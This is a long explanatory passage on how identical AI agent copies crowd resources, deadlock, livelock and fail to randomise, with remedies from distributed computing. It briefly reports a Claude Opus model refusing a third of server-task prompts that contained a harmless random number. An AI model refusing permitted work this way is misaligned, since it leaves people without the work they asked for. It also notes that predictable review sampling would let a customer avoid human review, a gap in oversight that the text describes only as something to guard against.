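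Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found a similar effect with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each of 16 agents had one job to submit to either server A, which could process six jobs per round, or server B, which could process two. Agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first chose A. The ten whose jobs A had not processed saw that B had been idle, and all moved there. The eight whose jobs B could not process then went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

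After three rounds, two jobs were still unfinished. The agents would have finished in three rounds if they had all kept returning to A, and in two if they had divided themselves correctly. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

The same counts were very useful in another version, where A stopped working and then recovered but the official capacity report was two rounds out of date. Agents could see from the counts that a request to A had succeeded. In one set of tests, agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 19.8% of their deadlines when they could see the counts and 74.0% when they couldn't. Feedback about the resource itself is valuable when agents would otherwise believe something false, but it is risky to show agents where the crowd is if they can all react at once, because the crowd will have moved by the time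 they arrive.

Feedback can also give agents reasons to act differently from one another. In the Kolkata restaurant problem, Polenakis and colleagues report that learning can raise the share of customers served from about 37% to between 50% and 80%. This is plausibly because a customer who was served can return to the same restaurant while the others look elsewhere. The 48 drivers on one slow road, by contrast, all got the same feedback.

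### Nine agents and eight places

Ezaki and colleagues then removed the effects of earlier choices by putting every group in the same position, with nine agents remaining and one round left. Server A had recovered and could process six jobs, and server B could process two, so eight of the nine jobs could still finish. The official report still listed A as unavailable, but all nine agents saw a record of a successful request to A.

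Agents running GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to server A, left server B idle and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents used both servers but favoured the smaller one, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Luna and Haiku used little or no extended reasoning, while Sol and Opus ran at medium reasoning effort, so more reasoning didn't prevent the crowding.

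If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B, so putting their own jobs ahead of the group's doesn't alone explain why the agents chose A. Haiku agents still all chose A when the researchers showed them that nine remained, so the problem wasn't only that they didn't know how many competitors they had.

Nine agents that choose independently with the same probabilities can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, which they do when each picks A about 74% of the time. None of the five models reached this average. If an outside coordinator assigned seven agents to A and two to B, the agents would complete eight jobs every time.

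Crowding onto one server doesn't always lead to lost jobs. Server A could have processed all the jobs if only six had remained, or all nine if there had been a second round. Ezaki and colleagues tested both situations with Luna and Haiku, and neither model lost any jobs. Crowding therefore matters less than whether the chosen server can process the jobs before the deadline.

### Giving copies the same number or different ones

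In the next test, each prompt also contained a number between 0 and 1, with no explanation of its purpose. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The researchers used the same 24 numbers equally often in both versions, so both contained the same prompts, grouped differently.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
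|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents sent 74% of their requests to A when they shared a number and 73% when their numbers differed. But when they shared a number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. When the numbers differed, the agents in each group split between A and B, and nine groups completed all eight jobs. In a related test, Sol agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7 and chose it about two-thirds of the time when it was higher.

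The team had found the same habit in an earlier experiment. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents in groups of four decided separately whether to participate in an activity, with a target of one-third participating. The penalty was the squared difference between the actual share and the target. Some prompts included an identifier of 32 digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a number on a scale from 0 to 1 and participate if that number was below one-third, although the prompt didn't suggest this.

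With private random identifiers or private random numbers, the average penalty was between 0.041 and 0.051, below the 0.056 expected from four independent agents (1/3 × 2/3, divided by 4). When all four agents received the same identifier, 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups were unanimous, and the average penalty rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. The variance formula predicts roughly this increase, because the variance is four times as large when the agents always match, which gives a penalty of 0.222.

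Different identifiers can also fail if their first digits are the same. One common format, UUIDv7, begins with the time of creation, so four identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Read as numbers between 0 and 1, all four were about 1/157, far below one-third. Sol agents participated 95% of the time and Gemini agents 93%.

Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem, but with a shared identifier, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. In all 768 cases, Sol, Luna and Gemini agents participated if and only if their number was below one-third.

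In the server test, by contrast, a private number alone didn't help Haiku and helped Luna only a little. Opus refused a third of the requests that included one. The participation task gave agents a target share to compare their number with, and the server task didn't. This may explain some of the difference, and may also help explain why private numbers had so little effect in the minority game.

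Ezaki and colleagues also tested a rule in the server task that told agents to choose B if they drew a number below 0.22 and otherwise to decide for themselves. This raised Haiku's average from 6.00 jobs to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B. When the rule instead sent everyone else to A, Sol and Haiku agents followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They still fell short of eight because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied from group to group.

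## Why do copies block one another over locks?

The agents that all crowded onto server A still finished about six jobs, but copies that compete for locks may finish none. Only one process can hold a lock at a time. This rarely causes trouble when a job needs one lock, because the holder will eventually finish and release it, but copies can block one another when a job needs two.

### Five philosophers and five forks

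In 1965 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set an exam exercise about computers competing for tape drives. It soon became known as the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat but can pick up only one at a time. The philosophers stand for processes and the forks for locks.

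Suppose they all follow the same rule: take the left fork when it is free, then the right fork when it is free, eat, and put both back. If all five get hungry at once, this happens:

1. Each philosopher sees a free fork on the left and takes it.
2. Each turns to the right and finds that a neighbour has that fork.
3. Each keeps the left fork and waits for the right one.
4. Nobody can eat, so nobody puts a fork back, and the waiting never ends.

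Copies that block one another over locks are in a deadlock, which requires four conditions at once: only one process can hold each resource at a time, processes keep what they have while they wait for more, nothing can take a resource away from its holder, and the processes wait in a circle, each for something the next one holds. Removing any one condition prevents deadlock.

The textbook way to remove the circle is to have everyone take resources in the same order. With the forks numbered from 1 to 5, each philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first. Four philosophers still start on the left, but the one between forks 5 and 1 starts on the right, with fork 1. A neighbour also starts with fork 1, so one of them must wait empty-handed. That leaves fork 5 free for the philosopher who already has fork 4.

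The same rule works for any number of processes and locks. A waiting process is always waiting for a higher-numbered lock than any it holds. In a circle of waiting processes, the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to where they started, which is impossible. The philosophers can all run the same program, because the numbers on the forks make their situations different. The drawback is that each process needs a list of its locks in advance. A process that holds lock 5 and then finds it needs lock 2 has to give up lock 5 and start again.

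### Why identical philosophers need a coin

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that identical philosophers without numbers can't solve the problem by following a fixed rule. Their argument resembles Angluin's, but the philosophers don't have to move simultaneously. Suppose they take turns around the table, each making one small move. If they all start a lap in the same state, they all end it in the same state. If one were eating at the end of a lap, all five would be, which is impossible because there aren't enough forks.

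Lehmann and Rabin's solution gives each hungry philosopher a coin:

1. Toss the coin to choose the left or right fork.
2. Wait until that fork is free and pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free, take it and eat.
4. If it isn't, put the first fork back and toss again.

Because of the last step, no philosopher holds one fork while waiting for another. But without the coin, all five could keep picking up their left forks together and putting them down together. With fair coins, all five choose the same side only one time in 16, and a philosopher who fails tosses again. Eventually, two neighbours will each reach first for the fork on the side away from the other person. Both leave the fork they share until last, so the first to reach for it will normally find it free.

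Lehmann and Rabin proved that the chance of all the philosophers going hungry for ever is zero, even if an adversary sees every past coin toss and decides who moves next. That adversary can still starve all but one of them. To protect each philosopher, they added a rule that a philosopher who has eaten more recently than a hungry neighbour must leave their shared fork alone.

Both methods depend on the philosophers sitting in a ring. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, showed that the methods fail when philosophers and forks can be connected in any arrangement, and proposed random priorities instead. This matters for agents because the files they share seldom form a ring.

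### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the problem to groups of five agents running the same model. On each turn, an agent saw which forks it held and whether the forks beside it were free. It could take the left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. The prompt explained the problem and told the agents to avoid deadlock. Games lasted up to 30 turns, and each setting had 20 or 30 games. The table shows how many ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

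| Model | All five move at once | One moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74%) | 60% (39–78%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86%) | 25% (11–47%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0% (0–11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97%) | 0% (0–11%) |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0% (0–11%) |

When all five moved at once, four of the models did clearly worse than random moves. GPT-5.2 may have done no worse, since its interval overlaps the one for random moves.

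In an excerpt from one game, three copies of GPT-5.2 each decided to follow a consistent order, and each then took its right fork. They seem to have partly reproduced the textbook solution, which puts the forks themselves in a single order that every philosopher follows. "Right fork first" only tells each philosopher which hand to use first, so when everyone follows it, it causes the deadlock it was meant to prevent.

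These models all date from 2025. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) tested groups of five agents running Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They deadlocked in 87% to 90% of games, both before and after reinforcement learning. Four commercial models and Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in fewer than 54% of games. The training may have failed partly because a game in which nobody ate could still earn a high reward. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

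### Messages, instructions and bigger tables

One round of messages between neighbours didn't help. Gemini still deadlocked in 87% of games, Llama's deadlock rate rose to 93%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 25% to 65%. In an earlier version of the study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that messages arrived a turn late and that agents did what they had said they would do less than half the time.

With three rounds of discussion before each move, none of Gemini's 20 games deadlocked, although so few games can't rule out a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. With five rounds, one of 20 games deadlocked. Sampling makes copies word their messages a little differently, and several rounds may give them time to turn a small difference into an agreement about who goes first. Three rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

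Letting agents remember the last three or five turns made no detectable difference. This fits Angluin's argument, because agents that have all made the same moves also have the same memories.

Changing the instructions was cheaper and worked as well. The researchers tried four other prompts with Gemini, for 20 games each.

| Instructions | Games ending in deadlock | Meals per turn, whole group |
|---|---|---|
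| Default | 90% | 0.15 |
| Rules only, with no mention of coordinating | 100% | 0 |
| Predict what your neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even numbers start on the right, odd numbers on the left | 0% | 0.73 |

That prediction worked here is surprising, because agents in Yuan and colleagues' ball-collecting test were poor at predicting which ball a copy would take. But the prompt here also told agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork. One agent waiting can be enough to break the circle, even if its prediction is wrong.

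Hasan and BusiReddyGari call the odd-and-even prompt "resource-ordering", but it numbers the philosophers, whereas the textbook rule numbers the forks. The prompt works because the philosophers can all end up waiting on one another only if everyone holds the fork on the same side. In a ring of five, it has the same effect as one particular numbering of the forks. But a folder of shared files has no left or right, so only the textbook rule can be applied to it. The odd-and-even prompt also divided the meals unevenly, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. The default prompt scored 0.83, though there was little food to share under it.

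Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten agents, the deadlock rate fell to 10% for Gemini (interval 4–26%) and 17% for Llama (7–33%). Hasan and BusiReddyGari argue that a total deadlock occurs only when every agent holds exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents.

That can't easily account for so large a drop. If each agent had a 98% chance of starting on the same side, all five would do so 90% of the time, and all ten 82% of the time. Gemini's groups of five ate so little that most of them probably got stuck early, when this calculation should apply. The prompt also told agents how many were at the table, which may have changed their behavior. Either way, the result does little to reassure anyone running a large group, because the benchmark counts only a complete standstill, not cases where nine agents are stuck behind one that is still eating.

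Even when agents moved one at a time and could see what the others had taken, Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of games and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Random moves never deadlocked under this arrangement. Claude's stuck groups hadn't formed the classic circle. Their agents chose to wait on about 36% of turns, compared with 11% for Gemini, and spent the rest mostly trying to take forks that weren't free. No agent got two forks or let go of a fork before time ran out. Waiting like this is a different failure from all the agents grabbing forks at once, and making them take turns doesn't fix it.

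### Locks on working systems

Agents can deadlock even when their tasks differ. Many systems use read locks, which several agents can hold on the same file at once, and write locks, which exclude every other agent. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents conflicting office tasks or server repairs and had them keep every lock until they finished. The pairs deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run.

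The agents blocked each other because they shared a habit of reading widely before acting. Each began by taking read locks on much of the system, and then couldn't change anything the other had read. In one run, the first agent was repairing several services while the second set up a trial copy of one of them. They deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The software cancelled the second agent's work and made it start again, so the pair took 53 seconds in total, compared with 50 if they had worked one after the other.

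Locking the files in a fixed order wouldn't have prevented these deadlocks. The agents discovered which files they needed as they worked, and two agents can deadlock over a single file if both hold a read lock on it and then both try to write. Running without locks was worse, with only 13% of those runs ending in a correct state. The researchers designed the pairs to conflict, so the 0.81 figure indicates what happens when agents clash but is little evidence of how often they clash in ordinary work.

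Software can also check a locking plan before agents use it. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write plans for sharing locks and messages in 48 tasks. A checking program then explored every possible order of events, within set limits, and reported any that led to deadlock. Thirty plans passed the first check, and the rest passed after at most four repairs.

Agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs when following checked plans and 31.1% when following unchecked plans. In a separate comparison, agents with checked plans and a monitor still deadlocked in 8.8% of runs because they took steps in the wrong order. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent given a locking rule in a prompt may not follow it exactly.

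### Livelock

In a livelock, agents keep acting but none makes progress. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one agent has to set x to half of y, another has to set y to half of x, and each hears about every change the other makes. Suppose x and y both start at 8. The first agent sets x to 4, so the second sets y to 2, so the first has to change x to 1, and so on without end. If the agents had a fixed order, the first would set x to 4, the second would set y to 2, and both would be done.

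*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can escape from a livelock. Agents in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 each choose one of two colours in every round, and try to differ from both neighbours. If they all start with the same colour, each has an obvious reason to switch, but they all switch together and match again. A ring with an odd number of agents always has at least one matching pair of neighbours, so the best possible result is one conflict.

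The researchers ran each setting five times for 15 rounds. In the table, 100% means one conflict throughout and 0% means no improvement on the starting position.

| How agents choose | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Reconsider the colour with a 30% chance each round | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Pick a random colour each round | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |

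The 30% rule beat o3 on every ring. In the ring of three, the rule makes some but not all agents switch 63% of the time, and any mixture of colours is the best possible result. On the two smaller rings, o3 scored only slightly better than random colours, because it usually stopped once it had found a good arrangement, while random agents kept changing theirs. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to break out of the loop.

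The agents wrote private notes that they could read in later rounds. Copies of o3 first noted that they should avoid their neighbours' colours. After a few rounds of flipping, some added a rule to wait a turn before switching. This rule helps only if some agents wait while others switch, since nothing would change if they all waited. In one ring of five, three agents kept their colours while the other two switched, and the group reached the best arrangement a round later. Random sampling had presumably made their notes differ.

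In a small trial on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 found a more reliable rule, under which the agent with the smallest number switches and the others stay put. The prompt supplied the numbers, telling each agent its own and its neighbours'. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also escaped, though Gemini's arrangement was less stable afterwards. All three models are also from 2025.

A weaker model can sometimes use a rule that it couldn't find itself. When the researchers gave o3's notes to copies of o3-mini, the copies escaped in two of three trials. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, found something similar when agents could exchange messages. On colouring and two related problems, agents did better with part of an algorithm in their prompts than with only a description of the task. Simple rules that relied on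 neighbours were more dependable than elaborate searches of the whole network.

Newer models can often agree on who should give way if they can tell the agents apart. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal each decided separately how to settle the conflict. Their decisions agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time for five of the seven models, including 99% for Gemma 4 12B, but only 71% and 61% of the time for two Llama models. Across all seven models, 9 trials failed, compared with 37 under a fixed rule based on the lowest agent number.

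## Which tie-breaking methods from distributed computing keep copies apart?

Long before language models existed, engineers developed two general ways to keep identical machines from interfering with one another. Each machine can use a random number to choose when or where to act, or each can be assigned its own name, turn or task. Ordinary software applies both methods reliably. Agents built on language models are harder to manage because they draw random numbers badly, can take minutes between checking a resource and using it, and sometimes ignore the rule they were given.

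### Random waits

In the early 1970s the University of Hawaii linked computers on different islands through ALOHA, a radio network. Its senders shared one channel, so two messages sent at the same time destroyed each other. In the version of ALOHA that divides time into slots, each computer with a message transmits in any given slot with probability p, and keeps trying until it gets an acknowledgement. A slot carries a message only if exactly one of the N computers transmits, which happens with probability

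N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹.

If ten computers each transmit with probability 0.1, exactly one transmits in about 39% of slots, which is the best rate that ten identical senders can reach. No computer transmits in 35% of slots, and transmissions collide in the other 26%. The same formula gives the chance of winning in the Platonia dilemma, where exactly one player must send a message for anyone to get the prize.

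Unlike Hofstadter's players, the computers can try again. If each waiting computer transmits with probability 1/n, where n is the number still waiting, all ten messages get through in about 23 slots on average. A timetable would need only ten slots, but someone would have to assign them. The random method requires a good estimate of n. If 30 computers are waiting and each transmits with probability 0.1, as if only ten were waiting, only 14% of slots succeed.

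Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, originally handled collisions with exponential backoff, which doesn't require an estimate of how many stations are competing. After a first collision, each station waits either 0 or 1 slots, chosen at random, and tries again. After a second collision it chooses from 0 to 3 slots, after a third from 0 to 7, and so on. Two stations therefore collide on the first retry with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, and on the third with probability 1/8, so all three retries fail only one time in 64. A crowded network has more collisions, so its stations wait longer and transmit less often. The range stops doubling at 1,024 slots, and a station gives up after 16 attempts.

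Programmers who borrow this method sometimes keep the doubling and leave out the random draw, so every client waits one second, then two, then four, and clients that failed together retry together every time. For agents, the length of a slot matters too. A slot on the original Ethernet lasted about 50 microseconds, long enough for a station to detect a collision. If an agent needs 20 seconds to prepare and upload its work, random waits of a few seconds won't separate it from its copies, so the slot must be at least 20 seconds long. The software around the agent should also handle the retries, since otherwise each one requires another call to the model.

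Jitter applies the same idea to any fixed delay. If 1,000 clients lose their connection at once and all retry exactly a minute later, the server gets 1,000 requests in an instant. If each client instead retries at a random moment within that minute, the server gets about 17 requests a second. Jitter spreads requests out but doesn't reduce their number, so it would have done little for Anthropic's flooded job queue. Those agents needed to ask less often, which doubling the waits achieves.

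Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds jitter to the start times of scheduled prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, this keeps many tasks from calling the company's servers at the same moment. Most recurring tasks start late by up to half the time between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes, so a task that runs every ten minutes can start up to five minutes late. One-off tasks set for the hour or half hour start up to 90 seconds early.

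A task that runs at equal intervals has the same delay every time. This makes it predictable, but two tasks with the same delay will coincide on every run. For exact timing, the documentation also suggests avoiding the hour and half hour, for example by using 9:03. Claude Code doesn't shift one-off tasks set at other minutes, so if many copies used that example, they would all start at 9:03.

### Random time limits in Raft

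Raft, a protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, uses random waits to choose a leader. It keeps the same records on several servers, and the leader sends the others a regular signal to show that it is still working. An election works as follows:

1. Each follower draws a random time limit, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and restarts its clock whenever it hears from the leader.
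2. If the leader falls silent, the follower with the shortest limit usually runs out of time first and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each server votes once per election, and a candidate with votes from more than half of the servers becomes leader.
4. If several candidates split the vote, they draw new limits and try again.

In Ongaro and Ousterhout's tests with five servers, elections without random time limits consistently took more than ten seconds because the servers kept splitting the vote. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness to the limits cut the median downtime to 287 milliseconds.

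An agent may be silent for 300 milliseconds because it is thinking or waiting for a tool, so a silence that short doesn't show that it has failed. The timeouts would have to last minutes, and they would have to vary by more than the time agents take to answer a request for votes. Software outside the model also has to track the time, because a model does no work between calls and can't detect that a leader has stopped sending messages.

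### Why the computer should make the draw

All these methods assume that each client makes its own fair draw. Language models do this poorly even when they understand the task. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models, 1,024 times each, to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If the choices were even, an attacker would hit an uninspected server 75% of the time. The models chose one server so rarely that an attacker who knew the pattern would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

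The same study measured the probability that models give each digit when asked for one from 0 to 9. With its thinking mode off, the small model Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, so two copies would match 54% of the time. The base version, before further training, put 5% to 14% on each digit, so its copies would match 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from a fair draw. The researchers suggest that the later stages of training make the problem much worse.

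Asking a model for a longer string can make collisions less likely. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models' four-digit PINs were close to uniform, though their numbers from −10 to 10 favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7. But long strings can still repeat. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6 for a password. The model wrote only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character password appeared 18 times. Two randomly chosen answers match about 13% of the time, so if 30 agents named their branches this way, about 55 pairs of agents would share a name. Raising the temperature to 1, the highest setting for Claude, made no clear difference.

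A model can also select cases at about the right rate and still be predictable. Ezaki and colleagues asked models to choose about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one test, GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 requests, not far from the target, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. A customer who controlled the identifier could have avoided review, and copies that received the same request would usually have made the same decision. When each request came with a computer-generated random number, four models followed that number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers.

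Letting a model run code doesn't completely solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, the models called Python's random-number function. The draws still came out the same, probably because the sandbox started each time from the same seed, the number from which a generator computes its whole sequence. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock helped, but some didn't follow the instruction. Draws made at almost the same moment, such as those of thirty copies started together, could also still be skewed towards certain numbers.

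Agents may not call the computer's random number generator. Irregular found that Claude Code running Opus 4.6 usually called it when asked to "generate" a password, but tended to write the password itself when asked to "suggest" one.

The software that launches the agents should therefore draw a random number separately for each copy, using the operating system's random number generator. It can put the number in the prompt, or apply it directly and tell the agent only what to do. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with four billion parameters or more could use a supplied random number to choose evenly among ten digits. But some models also need a rule for using the number, as when nine agents competed for eight server places.

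### Making randomness from text

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a prompt for models that have no access to a random number generator. The prompt instructs the model to write a random string and then work out its choice from the string. A common way to do this is to add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one.

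Adding many characters together can cancel out the bias in each one. Suppose a model has to toss a coin, and each character it writes has an odd code 70% of the time. One character alone would give a 70/30 coin. The total of n independent characters is even with probability

½ × [1 + (−0.4)ⁿ],

which for ten characters is 50.005%. The characters a model writes aren't fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a more elaborate calculation can also remove bias when they are related, as long as no character is too predictable.

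In tests of five models on five kinds of choice, such as a coin that should land on heads 30% of the time, the method brought results closer to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations. With the 30% coin, DeepSeek-R1's results were about as close to the target as those from a real random number generator. The method also made open-ended answers more varied, raising the average number of different answers out of eight from 4.70 to 6.19 on the hand-written questions from *NoveltyBench*.

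Two copies that write the same string and do the same arithmetic will make the same choice, and Claude's passwords show that a model can often repeat a string that looks random. Gu and colleagues found a similar bias when models had to invent their own seed. Their result may differ from Misaki and Akiba's because the strings in Misaki and Akiba's best tests came from models that had reasoned at length first, and longer reasoning produced more complex strings. Misaki and Akiba also warn that small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and that some models use only the first character. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes another remedy, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed outcomes instead of inventing them. A number from the computer is still simpler and safer where one is available.

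### Do models know when to randomise?

An agent with a perfect random number generator also has to realise that it should use it. Yang (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* with a game based on a Chinese story about horse racing. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both secretly choose a horse they haven't yet used, and the player with the faster horse wins a point. On average, no plan can beat a player who chooses at random. Before every choice, the software suggested a randomly drawn horse to each player, so the models only had to decide whether to take the suggestion.

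The weaker of the five models mostly stuck to their own plans, even when the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium strategy. Given the same hint, the stronger models tended to follow the suggestions when they played each other. They often ignored the suggestions against weaker opponents, which makes sense because a player can exploit a predictable opponent. All five models are now old, and each pair played only ten matches under each prompt.

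*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) gave four newer models a die and let them decide whether to roll it and how to weight the outcomes. Each agent had six neighbours on a grid and one of three roles, and the aim was for no neighbours to share a role. In the main test, an agent had one neighbour that shared its role, and switching roles would have left it with two or three. Keeping its role therefore looks best to each agent, but if every agent always does so, the group never removes its last conflicts.

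Claude Opus 5.5 switched after a die roll in 21 of 96 trials. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.2 Astra almost never did, and no model switched without the die. On a full grid of 81 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 removed every conflict by round 22 in one run and by round 34 in another. The other three models still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds.

When Wang asked for reasons in separate trials, Claude Opus 5.5 explained that the neighbour with the same role was in the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. Tied copies need this reasoning. But neighbours on the grid never moved at the same time, so the roll actually helped by letting an agent accept a temporary loss.

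Randomness doesn't always help. In another of Wang's tests, 12 agents travelled in opposite directions along three lanes. Without the die, about three GPT-6.2 Astra agents were stuck in an average round, because blocked agents kept repeating the same move. Giving them the die reduced that to fewer than 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5's moves already varied, and its lanes took longer to settle when it had the die.

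### Random names and musical chairs

Random draws can also assign resources permanently. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) analyses a rule called musical chairs. Each agent picks a seat at random, keeps it if nobody else picked it, and draws again otherwise. Two agents choosing between two seats have a one-in-two chance of separating in each round, so the chance that they still clash after ten rounds is one in 1,024. The draws must be private, like the numbers in the server test.

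Identical agents also can't separate if they can't detect collisions, as Zhang, Combes and Yang note. Two agents writing the same report in separate folders, for example, both succeed, so neither has a reason to draw again.

A random suffix usually prevents name clashes. Four hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and letters a to f) allow 65,536 suffixes. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, so the chance that any two share a suffix is about 435/65,536, or 0.7%. With 300 agents there are about a hundred times as many pairs, and the chance rises to about 50%. Eight characters reduce the risk for 30 agents to about one in ten million.

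These figures hold only if the computer generates the suffix at random. Even then, the suffix prevents only name collisions, and the agents may still duplicate one another's work.

### Claims that only one agent can win

To avoid duplicate work, agents need a way to claim tasks. If an agent checks whether a task is free and then marks it as taken in a separate step, a second agent can check in between and take the same task. The risk grows with the delay between the two steps. Suppose two agents arrive at random moments within ten minutes. If each takes two milliseconds between checking and marking, as an ordinary program might, they both get the task about once in 150,000 times. If each takes 20 seconds because the model generates text between the steps, they both get it about 7% of the time.

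An atomic claim checks whether a task is free and marks it as taken in a single operation. A database or file system carries out such operations one at a time, so exactly one agent succeeds, even if a thousand try at once. In one of Anthropic's projects, agents claimed tasks by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second one to choose another.

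The claim works only if both agents use the same name for the task. An agent that adds "parse_if_statement.txt" doesn't block one that adds "if_parser.txt". Copies are more likely than people to give the same task the same name, so their similarity helps here, but a fixed list of names is safer.

An atomic claim ensures that only one agent gets a task, but the others still have to find another one. If 30 agents work down the same list of 30 tasks at the same pace, one wins the first task, the other 29 all try the second, and so on. Claiming all 30 tasks takes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 attempts. That is a serious problem if each attempt needs a call to a model, though it hardly matters if a program makes them in milliseconds. The software should therefore offer a single command that claims the next free task.

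### Leases and fencing tokens

An agent that crashes while holding a lock can block the others indefinitely. A lease solves this by giving the lock an expiry time, which the holder can extend while it is still working. With a ten-minute lease, a crash blocks the others for at most ten minutes.

But the system can't tell a dead holder from a slow one. It may give the lock to a second agent while the first is still working, and the two may then overwrite each other. A fencing token prevents this. Each new lease comes with a higher number than the last, and the storage system refuses any write with a number lower than the highest it has seen. For example:

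1. Agent A gets a ten-minute lease on a file, with token 7.
2. A long test keeps A busy for 12 minutes, and the lease expires.
3. Agent B gets a new lease with token 8 and changes the file.
4. A finishes its test and tries to save its own version with token 7.
5. The storage system has already seen token 8, so it refuses A's change.

This protects the file, but A has wasted 12 minutes of work. It also doesn't help with actions that no storage system checks, such as sending an email.

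Choosing a lease length for an agent is hard because one task may take a minute and the next several hours. A background program can keep renewing the lease, but it may continue after the agent gets stuck in a loop, so renewal should depend on a sign of progress, such as a newly passed test. Even with leases, agents that need two locks should take them in the same fixed order, as in a standard solution to the dining philosophers problem. Otherwise, two agents can repeatedly block each other until their leases expire.

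### Assigning tasks by hashing

Agents can divide a list of tasks without claiming any of them if they all apply the same formula to it. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number, and the same text always produces the same number. With 30 workers numbered 0 to 29, each task goes to the worker whose number is the remainder when the task's hash is divided by 30. Every copy computes the same assignments, so no two work on the same task. The Leader and Follower labels worked the same way in the ball-collecting test.

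The split is uneven when there are few tasks. If 30 tasks go to 30 workers this way, every task has an owner, but on average about 11 workers get none while others get several. With 3,000 tasks, most workers get between 80 and 120.

Adding a 31st worker and dividing by 31 instead of 30 moves about 97% of the tasks to a different worker. Rendezvous hashing avoids most of these moves by calculating a score for every pair of task and worker and giving each task to the worker with the highest score. A new worker then takes over only the tasks on which it scores highest, about 3%. If a worker dies, its tasks wait until the others detect the failure and remove that worker from the calculation.

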